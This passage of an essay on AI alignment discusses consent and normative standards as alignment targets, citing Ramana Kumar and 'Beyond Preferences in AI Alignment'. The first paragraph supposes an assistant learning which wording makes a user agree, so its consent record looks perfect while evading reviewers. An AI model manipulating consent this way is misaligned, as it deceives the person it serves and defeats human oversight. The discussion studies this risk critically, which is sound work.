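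Ramana Kumar raises a harder problem in *Consent across power differentials*. Someone with a lot of control over another person, such as a babysitter over a child, can manipulate any sign of whether they are respecting that person's wishes, even by accident. An assistant trained to get permission could learn which wording makes Ana say yes, and her record would look perfect. Developers can avoid rewarding the assistant for each yes and store each question with its answer for review. Neither measure would be enough if the assistant understood Ana much better than its reviewers did.

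*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also rejects preferences as the target, but proposes normative standards that suit an AI system's role. For an assistant, these would surely include respect for consent, along with standards that Ana can't waive, such as traffic law. The assistant could still use preferences within those limits. If Ana and Carla let Ben take any route to the new flat, his assistant can avoid the street where their car was scratched last year.
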